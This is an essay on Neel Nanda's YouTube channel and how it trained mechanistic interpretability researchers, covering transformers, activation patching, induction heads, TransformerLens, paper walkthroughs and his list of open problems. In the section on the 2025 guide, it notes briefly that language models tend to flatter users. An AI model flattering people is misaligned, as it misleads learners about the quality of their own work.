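# Neel Nanda's YouTube channel and the training of interpretability researchers

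## Mechanistic interpretability in 2022 and Nanda's part in it

Neel Nanda's YouTube channel has long, mostly unedited videos about mechanistic interpretability, which uses a neural network's weights and activations to study how it works. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has run the channel since 2022. He talks through research papers, teaches the coding the field needs, and records himself doing research.

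A neural network turns an input into an output by simple arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. Training fixes some of these numbers, called weights or parameters. The others, called activations, are the intermediate results that the network computes for a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but nobody knows what they mean, as Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast in July 2025.

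Nanda usually explains the field by comparing it to working backwards from compiled software. A programmer writes source code with named variables and purposeful functions, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long series of machine instructions that a computer can execute but hardly anyone can read. Someone who has only the binary can still work out which instructions belong together and write readable code that does the same job. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as doing the same with a network, working back from the learned weights to algorithms that a human can follow. The comparison predates his teaching and appears in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", a 2021 Anthropic paper that he helped to write, in a passage that testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty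 of Interpretability*.

Unlike a compiled program, which somebody first wrote as readable source code, a network gets its weights from training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. Interpretability researchers are betting that these weights contain a comprehensible algorithm at all, and Nanda (2024), in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, called this the field's core hypothesis. When a questioner asked how one might falsify it, he said that this was really hard, since a failure to understand some part of a model may only mean that the researchers were not good enough.

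Mechanistic interpretability has become less ambitious since 2022. On the podcast AXRP in early 2023, Nanda said he aimed to recover the actual algorithms that a network runs. By 2025 he defined the field in one line as "using the internals of a model to understand it", and he thought the hope of fully understanding models had not worked out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he, Lewis Smith and six colleagues published in December 2025, describes their team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of direct use for safety. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The channel's early videos date from the more ambitious period.

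### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and other modern language models. A language model takes in a text and predicts what comes next.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI published in 2019, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

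Attention heads come first in each layer. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Nanda informally describes the query as the information a position needs, the key as what a position has to offer, and the value as the information itself. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights, multiplies by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions.

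Next comes an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. It reads the vector that attention has just updated and adds an output of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the usual division of labour: heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform features and often retrieve facts. If h is the residual stream before a layer, then after it

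h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

GPT-2 small repeats this twelve times. It then multiplies the vector at the last position by a final learned matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

This addition makes the model much easier to analyse. The final vector equals the initial one plus everything the heads and MLPs added, so a researcher can split the score for a single word into contributions from each head and MLP. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum, but Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, researchers can treat it as little more than a constant factor.

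### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable task, though Nanda calls the term fuzzy. One of the better-understood circuits in his glossary completes sentences such as "After John and Mary went shopping, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". To do this, the model has to detect which name appears twice and output the other one.

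To find which components of a model produce its answer, researchers stop the model partway, change an activation, and let it continue. Looking at activations is not enough, because many differ from one sentence to the next without affecting the answer. In activation patching, researchers take the new value from another run of the same model to test what that value causes.

With the sentence above, the experiment takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on the original sentence and saves every activation. She then changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and runs the model again. In the third run she keeps the altered sentence but, at one layer and one token position, replaces the vector with the one saved from the original run. She measures the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". If the gap shifts back towards "Mary", the vector at that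 position carries information that decides the answer.

A patch at the altered name, before the first layer, is certain to restore "Mary" completely, because it turns the second sentence back into the first. A patch at the last word, after the final layer, is also certain to restore it, because the model computes its prediction from there. Somewhere in between, the information must move from the name to the last word, and only attention heads can move it. Patching each layer and position in turn shows where that happens. Patching the output of single heads then narrows the search to the ones responsible.

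A positive result shows only that a component matters for this pair of sentences. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### Why an outsider could start alone, and why few could

The example sentence is twelve tokens long and GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so the full search takes 144 short runs. OpenAI gives away the model's weights, and Google's Colab service lets people run notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) on a graphics processor for free in a web browser. The search takes about a minute there, so a beginner with a wrong idea can find out and try another the same morning. Few branches of AI research cost so little to enter. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda said that private models and large computing budgets mattered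 much less in his field than in other alignment work, although he worked at Google DeepMind himself.

Some results on small models also held for larger ones. Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, in two-layer models, and then found them in every larger model they checked.

Nanda's best-known solo result came from something smaller still, a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. He noticed that the model's internal values were full of periodic patterns, and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Six frequencies mattered and the rest were negligible. The model, it turned out, treated each number as an angle. Its lookup table converted the inputs a and b into sines and cosines, and its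 MLP multiplied these together in line with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where w is one of the frequencies. Adding angles carries you round a circle, so the remainder takes care of itself. To check this account, Nanda deleted the parts of the computation that it called essential, and performance collapsed. When he deleted everything else, performance slightly improved. It is hard to ask for a cleaner reverse-engineering result, though a toy model trained on one arithmetic task is also about the friendliest case that the core hypothesis could meet.

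The obstacle in 2022, then, was the literature rather than the equipment. Barez and colleagues trace work on the insides of neural networks back to the 1980s, and between 2016 and 2019 language researchers catalogued in detail what information a model's activations contain. But only a handful of long papers took transformers apart component by component, in the way described above, and their writers were addressing colleagues. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" introduced much of the vocabulary and way of thinking that later work assumed. Nanda considers it the best paper he has worked on, but also one that most people do not understand. Several people told him that they had read it, made nothing of it, and followed it only after hearing him talk it through. These reports may be biased, since they come from satisfied viewers and Nanda himself relayed them. Still, his complaint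 in the glossary is specific and plausible. He says the field's jargon was scattered across papers that were well written, but that nobody had designed as an introduction.

Newcomers also had hardly anyone to ask for help. In the 2023 interview, Nanda recalled that the field he entered was one tiny group of researchers around Chris Olah, and he agreed with his host's figure of about five people. Newcomers in 2022 had to learn from the papers, while those starting in late 2026 can use the survey by Barez and colleagues, which runs to more than 180 pages but comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings.

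### From Cambridge to Google DeepMind

Nanda graduated from Cambridge in 2020 with a degree in pure mathematics. He was already teaching by then. In *About Me*, he lists ten hours of revision lectures, sets of notes for most second-year courses, and a collection of almost a thousand student reviews of Cambridge mathematics courses. He also started a blog to practise being less of a perfectionist, and published each post as a first draft with minimal editing. He takes much the same approach to his videos.

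He had interned at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent the year after graduation interning at three places that worked on AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. By his own account, none of the work he did there really clicked. Then Olah, whose earlier work on image models had founded this line of research, offered him a job at Anthropic. Nanda worked under him on language models and co-wrote the two papers on the transformer framework and induction heads, published around the end of 2021 and the start of 2022.

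He left Anthropic to work independently, and during this period he did the modular addition research and began to produce a lot of teaching material. He says this was also when he became sure that he wanted to stay in the field, because for once the result was clearly his own. The period was short, and in early 2023 AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, introduced him as someone pursuing his own research, producing resources to build up the field, and about to join DeepMind.

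Later that year The Inside View called him a research engineer there. By July 2024 he was speaking of "my team", and Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described him as leading it at 26. In June 2026, his own site and his profile on the website of MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, still described him as running the team. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) places him at Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026, in a public dispute with Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire over how readable individual neurons are. Cammarata once recorded himself reading an interpretability paper, and Nanda credits that video with giving him the idea for his own.

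### TransformerLens

While he was independent, Nanda also began TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting and editing the internals of language models, which he first called EasyTransformer. Ordinary software for running a language model returns a prediction and gives little access to the steps in between. A researcher who wanted the residual stream at layer six had to read the model's code, find the right spot, and attach a "hook", a small function that runs whenever the model reaches that point. She had to repeat this work for a different family of models because its parts were named and arranged differently.

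TransformerLens loads many published models into one common layout and puts a hook point at each important activation. One command runs the model on a text and stores the activations under standard names. Another runs the model with a user-written function that can overwrite any of those activations. The John and Mary experiment requires little more than these two commands, and the code for the whole search fits on one screen. The library also splits the residual stream into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. Seven Mental's *Neel Nanda*, an entry in a personal wiki, lists the hooks and this splitting as the library's main attractions and calls it the most widely used open-source toolkit in the field. That ranking is plausible, but a personal wiki is weak evidence for it.

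Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, later maintained the library for a time. According to MATS, he now heads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

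## What the videos teach and how

TransformerLens shortens the code for an experiment, but a newcomer still has to understand the papers, know in detail how a transformer works, and decide what to try first. Nanda's videos come in three main kinds, which roughly match those needs. In a paper walkthrough, he reads through a paper and explains what it claims and how far he, as an insider, believes it. In a coding tutorial, the viewer writes a working transformer. In a research recording, the viewer watches Nanda do a small project in real time, including his mistakes and how he decides what to do next. The channel also has recorded talks, including one from November 2025 on what matters now in the field.

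### Reading a paper aloud

Nanda posted the first walkthrough on his site on 14 October 2022. He had recorded it one evening in a call booth at Constellation, a co-working space in the San Francisco Bay Area, talking about "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" until three in the morning. He told The Inside View that he prepared very little, spoke into his laptop's built-in microphone and drew diagrams on its trackpad. The video runs for two hours and 50 minutes, according to a listing headed *real-time research walkthrough* on a site that reposts videos.

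The British political strategist Dominic Cummings shared the three-hour video. Nanda put its views at about 5,000 in 2023 and about 30,000 in 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that it was one of the most popular videos on his channel.

In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda promised to say which parts of the paper he co-wrote were underappreciated, which were a waste of time, and which he thought would or would not hold up when other people repeated the work. Co-authors seldom make such remarks in print. He warned that the opinions were his own and that his co-authors might disagree with any of them.

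### The induction head as an example

One of the paper's main discoveries is the induction head, which Nanda likes to explain with his own name. Suppose a text contains "Neel Nanda" and "Neel" appears again later. (For simplicity, treat each name as one token.) "Nanda" is then a very good guess for the next word, though it would be a poor guess after "Neel" in most texts. To make this guess, the model has to find the earlier "Neel" and identify the word that followed it.

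A single head can't easily do this. It compares the query at the second "Neel" with the key at each earlier position separately, and the key at "Nanda" contains information only about that word and its position, not about the "Neel" before it.

The model uses two heads in sequence. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from "Nanda" to the token before it, "Neel", and copies that token's identity to the "Nanda" position. The residual stream there then contains both the word itself and a mark meaning "preceded by Neel". In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these marked vectors. Its query at the second "Neel" matches the mark, so the head attends to "Nanda" and copies that word across, which raises its score as the next token.

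The matching step is short enough to write down. Let x_i be the vector for the token at position i, and let P be the matrix with which the previous-token head copies information forward. If we ignore everything else in the model, the induction head's score for attending from position i to position j is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K P x_{j−1})

where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Training makes this score large when token i and token j−1 are the same. The head therefore lands one place after the earlier copy, which is where the answer is. Nanda and his colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another head's key. He coined the term while working on the paper, along with Q- and V-composition for the routes through the query and the value.

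Random text is a good test of this account because the model cannot rely on which words usually go together. When researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it, induction heads still find the earlier copy and predict what came next. When a token has not occurred before, they mostly attend to the first token and do nothing. Anthropic's researchers checked models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda told The Inside View that he had since found induction heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion.

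The paper expresses the matching step as a tensor product of three matrices, compact notation that readers can easily get stuck on. One viewer, a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, had tried to read the paper before with little success and came back to it for a reading group. The student reported understanding the overall results pretty well after the video, and found it most useful to hear which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, such as the tensor products, did not.

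Another viewer was grateful but still lost, and expected to rewatch at least parts of the video. This viewer found the section on induction heads the hardest to follow and wanted more examples or a demonstration. The viewer also suggested that Nanda use a drawing tablet or typed equations instead of trackpad sketches, and link to the other papers he mentioned. An hour or two of preparation would have fixed most of these problems. These comments, like the reports Nanda relayed, probably leave out people who gave up after ten minutes.

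### Walkthroughs with guests

Nanda found that he put off recording alone but showed up when he had agreed to read a paper with someone, so many of the later walkthroughs are conversations.

The first of these on his site, from 7 November 2022, covers a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about John and Mary. Nanda had not worked on the paper, and in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* he says he made the video partly to understand the paper better. Three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, joined him. They spend just under an hour on the main ideas, then read through the technical details in a second part for anyone who wants more.

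Authors also know what they failed to explain. In the notes to the video, Variengien asks what happens inside the circuit on sentences designed to make it fail, and what the MLPs contribute. Conmy points out that GPT-Neo, another model of the same size, does the task by combining MLPs, and suggests working out how. A viewer who has just followed the original analysis could start on any of these questions.

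Two weeks later, Nanda read the follow-up paper on induction heads with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning, which provides machine learning courses. In the video, *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda says he hopes people who haven't read the paper can follow, though he expects viewers who already understand transformers to get more out of it. He and Frye got only partway through the paper in an hour.

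He also urged other researchers to make videos like these, because the ratio of effort to usefulness was "way better than writing papers". The difference in effort is easy to believe, since a video takes an evening and a paper takes months. His evidence of usefulness was little more than viewers' reactions. Other walkthroughs cover modular addition, automated methods for finding circuits, and heads that suppress copying, several of them in three parts. When the host of The Inside View told Nanda that he listened to one at the gym, Nanda protested that the diagrams were the entire reason it was not a podcast.

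### Writing GPT-2

Most walkthroughs assume that the viewer knows what a transformer is. The tutorial "What is a Transformer?" explains this in about an hour, and in its sequel the viewer writes GPT-2. Nanda supplies a template notebook with gaps to fill and tests for the code, but the viewer has to write every part of the model, from the first lookup table to the final scores.

The tests matter because a transformer can be wrong without crashing. If the viewer forgets the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions, the code still runs and prints reasonable-looking numbers. But during training the model has access to the word it is supposed to predict. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that ordinary programs tend to produce an error message when they fail, while machine learning code often just performs badly.

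Before he made the tutorial, Nanda had already recommended coding and training a tiny GPT-2 as a good but hard exercise. He wrote that anyone who could do it basically understood the whole architecture. One learner's experience, described in *transformers explained again*, supports him. After reading several explanations and watching several videos, the learner still had gaps. Following one of Nanda's videos and writing all the code alongside it filled many of them, "though that took a while". It is hard to tell how much the video helped and how much the typing did. In 2025, when language models could do much of this coding, Nanda advised that people coding in order to learn should write the code themselves and use the models only as tutors.

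### Watching research happen

Nanda knows where a tutorial will end up, but he starts a research recording with only a question and a few guesses. The first, *Real-Time Research Recording*, was posted on 1 November 2022 and lasts 98 minutes. In it, he asks what happens if you train a small transformer to predict the previous token without positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position.

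This is one of the easiest tasks to set a model that has positional information. Nanda's two-layer model had none, so its attention heads had no obvious way to tell which key was adjacent, but it learned to work out the positions.

The causal mask offers a way. The fourth token can attend to four tokens and the tenth to ten, so a model that can count what is visible knows where it is. Here is an illustration of how that could work, which may not be what Nanda's model did. Suppose that a head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly, and that the sequence opens with a special token whose value is 1, while every other token has the value 0. At position i the head outputs the average

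(1 + 0 + … + 0) / i = 1/i

which is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at the first four positions. The first layer's MLP can turn these numbers into position labels, and a head in the second layer can use the labels to look one place back.

The special first token matters here because a model without positional embeddings can't tell positions apart when all the tokens are identical. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that in this case every head attends evenly and the output is the same at every position, since averaging copies of the same value gives the same result however many there are.

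*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the general two-step strategy is possible, in which one layer recovers absolute positions and later layers attend according to the distance between tokens. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. There is a hint that it did in Nanda's case, because one viewer noticed what looked like fairly clean positional embeddings coming out of the first layer's MLP near the end of the video.

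Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) had seen the effect seven months before Nanda, when they trained full language models without positional embeddings for *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. Their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same design with learned positional embeddings. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, and lower is better.) They also trained a model that fills in missing words and, without a causal mask, can look in both directions. Removing its positional embeddings raised perplexity from about 4 to 147, which is strong evidence that the causal mask supplies the missing positional information in the other models.

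Haviv and colleagues then trained a small classifier to guess each token's position from the model's activations. Its guesses were accurate early in a sequence and less so further along. Counting by fractions would produce this pattern, because 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart while 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001, but other mechanisms might produce it too. Measurements in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* suggest that trained models mostly use the distance between tokens, and *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to similarity between nearby embeddings.

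Nanda learned of the 2022 paper only when people pointed it out after he had posted the video. He cheerfully accepted it as complementary work. This is useful for beginners to see, because an experienced researcher had spent an evening on a question that was already partly answered and still learned something from his own small model.

About 15 minutes of the recording go on a bug. During training, the model's error kept jumping up, and Nanda tried to find out why. A viewer later offered a diagnosis. Training code often starts with small adjustments and increases them to full size over, say, the first 100 steps, using a multiplier of

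min(1, step/100)

The viewer was fairly sure that Nanda had typed max instead of min. With max, the multiplier stays at 1 for the first 100 steps and then grows without limit, so the adjustments are ten times too big by step 1,000. This would explain why training went well for a while and then failed. A paper about the finished model would not mention the mistake.

### Exploration, the stage that papers leave out

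In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda divided research into three stages, which he calls explore, understand and distil. Exploring means finding out which questions make sense, before the researcher has a hypothesis. Understanding means testing a specific hypothesis until the researcher believes it or drops it. Distilling means making the result rigorous and explaining it to other people.

Nanda thinks exploration often takes up more than half of an interpretability project, and that many beginners don't know it is a stage. They have no hypothesis or clear plan, so they conclude that they are failing. He advises researchers to judge this stage by how much they learn, to prefer quick, rough methods that give them plenty to look at, and to ask every day or two whether they have learned anything new. If they haven't, it may be time to change tools.

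A finished paper hides all this because readers remember only a few ideas from a paper. Nanda therefore tells writers to build it around those ideas and the evidence for them, and not to recount everything they did. This improves the paper, but someone who learns research from papers alone sees mainly the last stage and a tidied version of the second.

The most specific praise for the positional recording came from a viewer who realised, while watching Nanda, that their own experiments had no theory behind them. They had multiplied matrices together and plotted the results, but when an interesting picture appeared, they didn't know what to do with it. Nanda replied that forming and testing guesses is a good way to work, but that sometimes you have to run the standard tools on a problem first to get any guesses. For example, he had not expected a model to do modular addition with trigonometry.

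These two pieces of advice are in tension, and the host of The Inside View pressed him on this in 2023. Nanda answered that a researcher should have a couple of hypotheses and expect both to be wrong, because it is hard to notice a surprise when you have no idea what is going on. He also said that loosely directed poking around had been his most productive way of working. A viewer who accepts all of this may still not know when to stop poking around and commit to a guess, but a recording at least shows one person making that choice repeatedly.

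Five viewers watched the positional recording together and, for practice, kept pausing to predict what would come next. The main complaint concerned Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types. Nanda explained the code he wrote himself, but when Copilot filled in several details at once, he did not always say what the code did or why he wanted it. He replied that he would bear this in mind and wondered whether he should turn Copilot off.

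Nanda said he chose a small, self-contained toy question because it would make a good example, and that he would not have published the recording if it had been too much of a mess. So viewers see real confusion, but on a question that someone with good judgement had already selected. Choosing questions is a skill that people more often learn from a mentor.

The later recordings are mostly longer. One pair, on "mover heads", which copy a word from earlier in the text to the output, lasts almost five hours. Another deals with how a one-layer model balances brackets. By the time of the 2023 interview, Nanda had published seven hours of research recordings and had another 16 hours he had not got round to releasing. He had recorded those on Zoom calls, after announcing that he would be doing research for the next few hours and that anyone could watch. He recommended this as a way to get work done.

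## How the videos fit with the written guides and the list of open problems

Nanda's written guides set out the order in which learners were meant to use the videos. The main one, "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", opens the series of posts he built in December 2022 around a list of unsolved research questions. He wrote it for people who already knew they wanted to learn the subject. He apologised at the start for linking mostly to his own material, since few other people were making any.

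Nanda wrote that newcomers should spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the internals of models. Simple experiments on small models take minutes, so he sees no sharp boundary between reading and research. He advises anyone who wants to understand a paper deeply to load the model it describes and test the basic claims.

### From first steps to a first project

The first step is general machine learning. A learner has done enough when she can write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Nanda set this bar low because people often overestimate how much background they need, and they can go back when they notice a gap. The second step is to understand transformers well enough to have some intuition for which algorithms they can and can't carry out. The third is to learn the tools through Callum McDougall's exercises on TransformerLens and induction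 heads, where the learner should understand 80% of the solutions. An optional fourth step is to read Nanda's glossary and understand the gist of most of it.

After that, the guide offers three paths. A learner can replicate a published paper's results and extend them, which is Nanda's default suggestion for anyone unsure which path to take. She can pick an open problem, which he expects to be a less gentle introduction. Or she can read around the field, studying a few important papers closely and doing little skimming. He advises anyone who has been stuck on one path for several weeks to try another for a few days.

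Videos are useful on each path. Learners looking for a paper can browse the walkthroughs until one excites them. Nanda points those about to tackle an open problem to a video of research in progress. For people reading widely, he recommends the walkthroughs of three papers (the transformer framework, induction heads, and the circuit that handles John and Mary) before they go too deep into the papers themselves. He still wants them to produce something of their own afterwards, such as a blog post or a notebook that replicates the key claims.

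Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* compresses the material into a few steps to fit a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research. Participants first watch "What is a Transformer?", then skim the TransformerLens demonstration, copy it into a free online notebook, choose a problem and start. Nanda also recommends the GPT-2 tutorial, which involves an hour and a half of video and two to eight hours of coding, but does not require it. Participants go back to the teaching material only when they need it for their problem.

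### The 200 problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has an introduction and nine posts, one for each category of problem. One reader made a spreadsheet to see everything in one place, sorted by difficulty. An online table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, came from the same effort. It has 339 rows, partly because it splits compound questions into separate rows. Each problem has a difficulty rating from A, the easiest, to D.

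| Category | Rows | Rated A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | What can a three-layer model do that a two-layer one can't? (B) |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 5 | How does a model turn "Katy Johnson" into "katy_johnson" for an email address? (B) |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | How does a small model sort a list of fixed length? (A) |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | How does an induction head store which of 50,000 tokens it is copying in 64 dimensions? (B) |
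| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Why does a model learn five-digit addition in sudden jumps, one per digit? (B) |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | When does activation patching give a misleading answer? (B) |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Do image generators have neurons for artistic styles? (B) |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | How does a small agent that plays Pong work? (B) |
| Learned features | 63 | 25 | Which neurons tell the animal "bat" from the sports equipment? (A) |

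Nanda urged beginners to stick to problems rated A or B and to choose one that felt as if it should be really easy. He warned that a newcomer's sense of difficulty would be "wildly, wildly miscalibrated". He advised anyone who could not decide to try five problems for a day or two each and continue with their favourite.

Nanda also released 12 toy language models with one to four layers, which TransformerLens can load. They come in three designs, one with attention alone and two with different kinds of MLP. He gave them all the same starting weights and the same training text in the same order, so that researchers could compare the designs without differences in the data affecting the results.

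He also promoted the list on stage. He told one large audience with very mixed backgrounds that his talk was partly an advertisement for it. He went through modular addition, induction heads and other results, and attached open questions to them, such as whether further training that makes a model better at a particular task strengthens existing circuits or builds new ones. People who did not know what a transformer was could go to his tutorials.

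### Finding the larger of two numbers

Problem 3.5 in the table is to work out how a small transformer computes the minimum or maximum of two whole numbers. It has an A rating and belongs to the algorithmic category, which Nanda thought was the most likely to give hackathon participants a satisfying conclusion. He offered them a research recording and its notebook as a demonstration, so a beginner could adapt the notebook's code.

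To train a model to find the maximum, she might give it two numbers from 0 to 99 followed by an equals sign and have it output the larger one. She can train on most of the 10,000 possible pairs and keep the rest to check that the model hasn't just memorised its answers. The simplest design to try first would be one attention head and no MLP.

Before she looks inside, she writes down a guess. Perhaps the head at the equals sign attends to the larger number and copies it to the output. If so, the attention score for a number n should rise with n. Suppose that it equals cn for some constant c, and that the head ignores the equals sign itself. For two different numbers a and b, the larger then receives an attention weight of

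1 / (1 + e^(−c|a − b|))

With c = 2, this is 0.88 for neighbours such as 41 and 42, and above 0.99 once the numbers are three apart.

She can test the guess directly on the weights. She computes the attention score between the equals sign and each of the 100 numbers and plots the results, which should climb from left to right. Then she works out how much attending to each number raises the score of every possible answer. In a 100-by-100 grid of these effects, the diagonal should stand out, because attending to 42 should favour the answer 42.

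The guess also implies that if the curve dips, so that 58 scores higher than 59, the model will probably get that pair wrong. Finally, she can force the head to attend to the smaller number, which should make the model answer with that number. If any of these checks fails, she has to find out what the model does instead. Nanda says that junior researchers most often go wrong by inventing an elaborate explanation and missing a simple one. Simple explanations are easy to check on a task this small.

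Problem 3.21, rated A, is close in topic to the first research recording. The task is to work out how a one-layer model predicts the previous token when it has rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Someone called Eric added a code repository for the problem to the table in 2023. Eric may never have watched the video, but the repository is the sort of follow-up that Nanda hoped for.

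### What became of the list

*By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a small play-money prediction market, counted 12 problems with recorded work on 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list came out. At one point, the market's price implied that 23% of the problems would be solved by the start of 2025.

A dozen rows of the table now have dated notes from people who worked on a problem or meant to. One contributor, Kunvar, wrote five of the notes. In the latest note, from April 2024, Pablo Hansen describes a hackathon project on how GPT-2 continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". He found components that several such tasks share, including one attention head that outputs the next member of a sequence, but he called the work rushed and crude.

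This is a sparse record for 339 rows, but it depends on people reporting their own work, and few researchers update a spreadsheet after publishing. For example, problem 6.39 is to test whether GPT-3 can work out what a neuron responds to from the texts that activate it most. OpenAI published a similar study using GPT-4 in 2023, but the row has no dated note. The table therefore can't show how many problems people solved, let alone how many of those people got the problem from the list.

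Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation whose interpretability team published its own list of project ideas in mid-2024, was more favourable. It described earlier lists such as Nanda's as very useful to people breaking into the field, but said that many of his ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Much of Apollo's list concerned sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to split a model's activations into many rarely active features. That list also dated quickly. Little more than a year later, Nanda was describing incremental work on sparse autoencoders as a fad.

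### The 2025 guide

Nanda's newer guide, "How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher" (September 2025), sets stricter time limits. Learners spend at most a month on the basics and should not expect to feel finished. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well.

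This schedule is based on how quickly learners get feedback on each skill. A learner finds out within minutes or hours whether her code works, but she may need weeks to learn whether she chose the right experiment and months to learn whether her research idea was good. Nanda therefore tells people to practise the skills with fast feedback first and to rely on other people's work for what they lack, for example by extending somebody else's paper. The 2022 guide already included short trial projects, but learners set their own pace.

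Nanda still recommends the two GPT-2 videos to learners who don't know where to begin, alongside ARENA's exercise on the same subject. He mentions the research recordings twice, once as examples of tiny exploratory projects and once to show how fast to work. For quick experiments, he thinks a new plot every few minutes is about right. He no longer tells learners to watch particular paper walkthroughs before they read, and now links to the whole channel in a section on getting to know the literature.

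Language models now do much of that job. Nanda suggests giving a model "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the subject of his first walkthrough, and asking it to write exercises. He also recommends using a model to learn the field's main techniques. The learner describes each one in her own words, and the model, with a survey paper loaded for reference, corrects her until she gets it right. A model can also write coding exercises with gaps to fill in and tests, much like the template notebook for the GPT-2 tutorial.

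Language models tend to flatter users, so Nanda tells learners to pretend that somebody else wrote their explanation and to ask for brutal criticism of it. For facts they can't check themselves, they should ask several models and compare the answers.

Nanda expected this advice to go out of date fast, and newer models have since replaced the ones he named. For many learners, a model that can answer questions about a particular equation is plainly better than a three-hour recording. The viewer who got lost in the section on induction heads could now ask a model for another example. A model is a weaker substitute for Nanda's opinions about which parts of his own paper were a waste of time, because he had never put some of them in writing. The research recordings are even harder to replace, because learners watch them to see how a person decides what to do next.

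### Whether the older videos teach superseded work

In the same guide, Nanda lists past fads that newcomers may mistake for current research, and several of them are subjects of his own videos. He no longer recommends work on toy models of algorithmic tasks, including his own on modular addition. He thinks this work has shown that such models are sometimes interpretable, but he doubts that deeper findings about them will carry over to real models. He also thinks that finding a circuit, as in the paper on John and Mary, is no longer enough. Researchers could find the components responsible for a task but often had no obvious next step. Sparse autoencoders are the most recent fad on the list, though he objects to small refinements of the method, not to its use as a tool.

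In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues went further. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that they had made significant tactical errors during a year spent largely on sparse autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would also concentrate on work likely to help with safety soon, much of it within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gave was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read the output may miss problems.

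A long-standing sceptic made a harsher version of the objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but argued that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the approach had dominated for years. If he is right, the videos taught methods that later became outdated and also helped draw newcomers into a research programme that Nanda, its best-known teacher, now thinks received too much attention.

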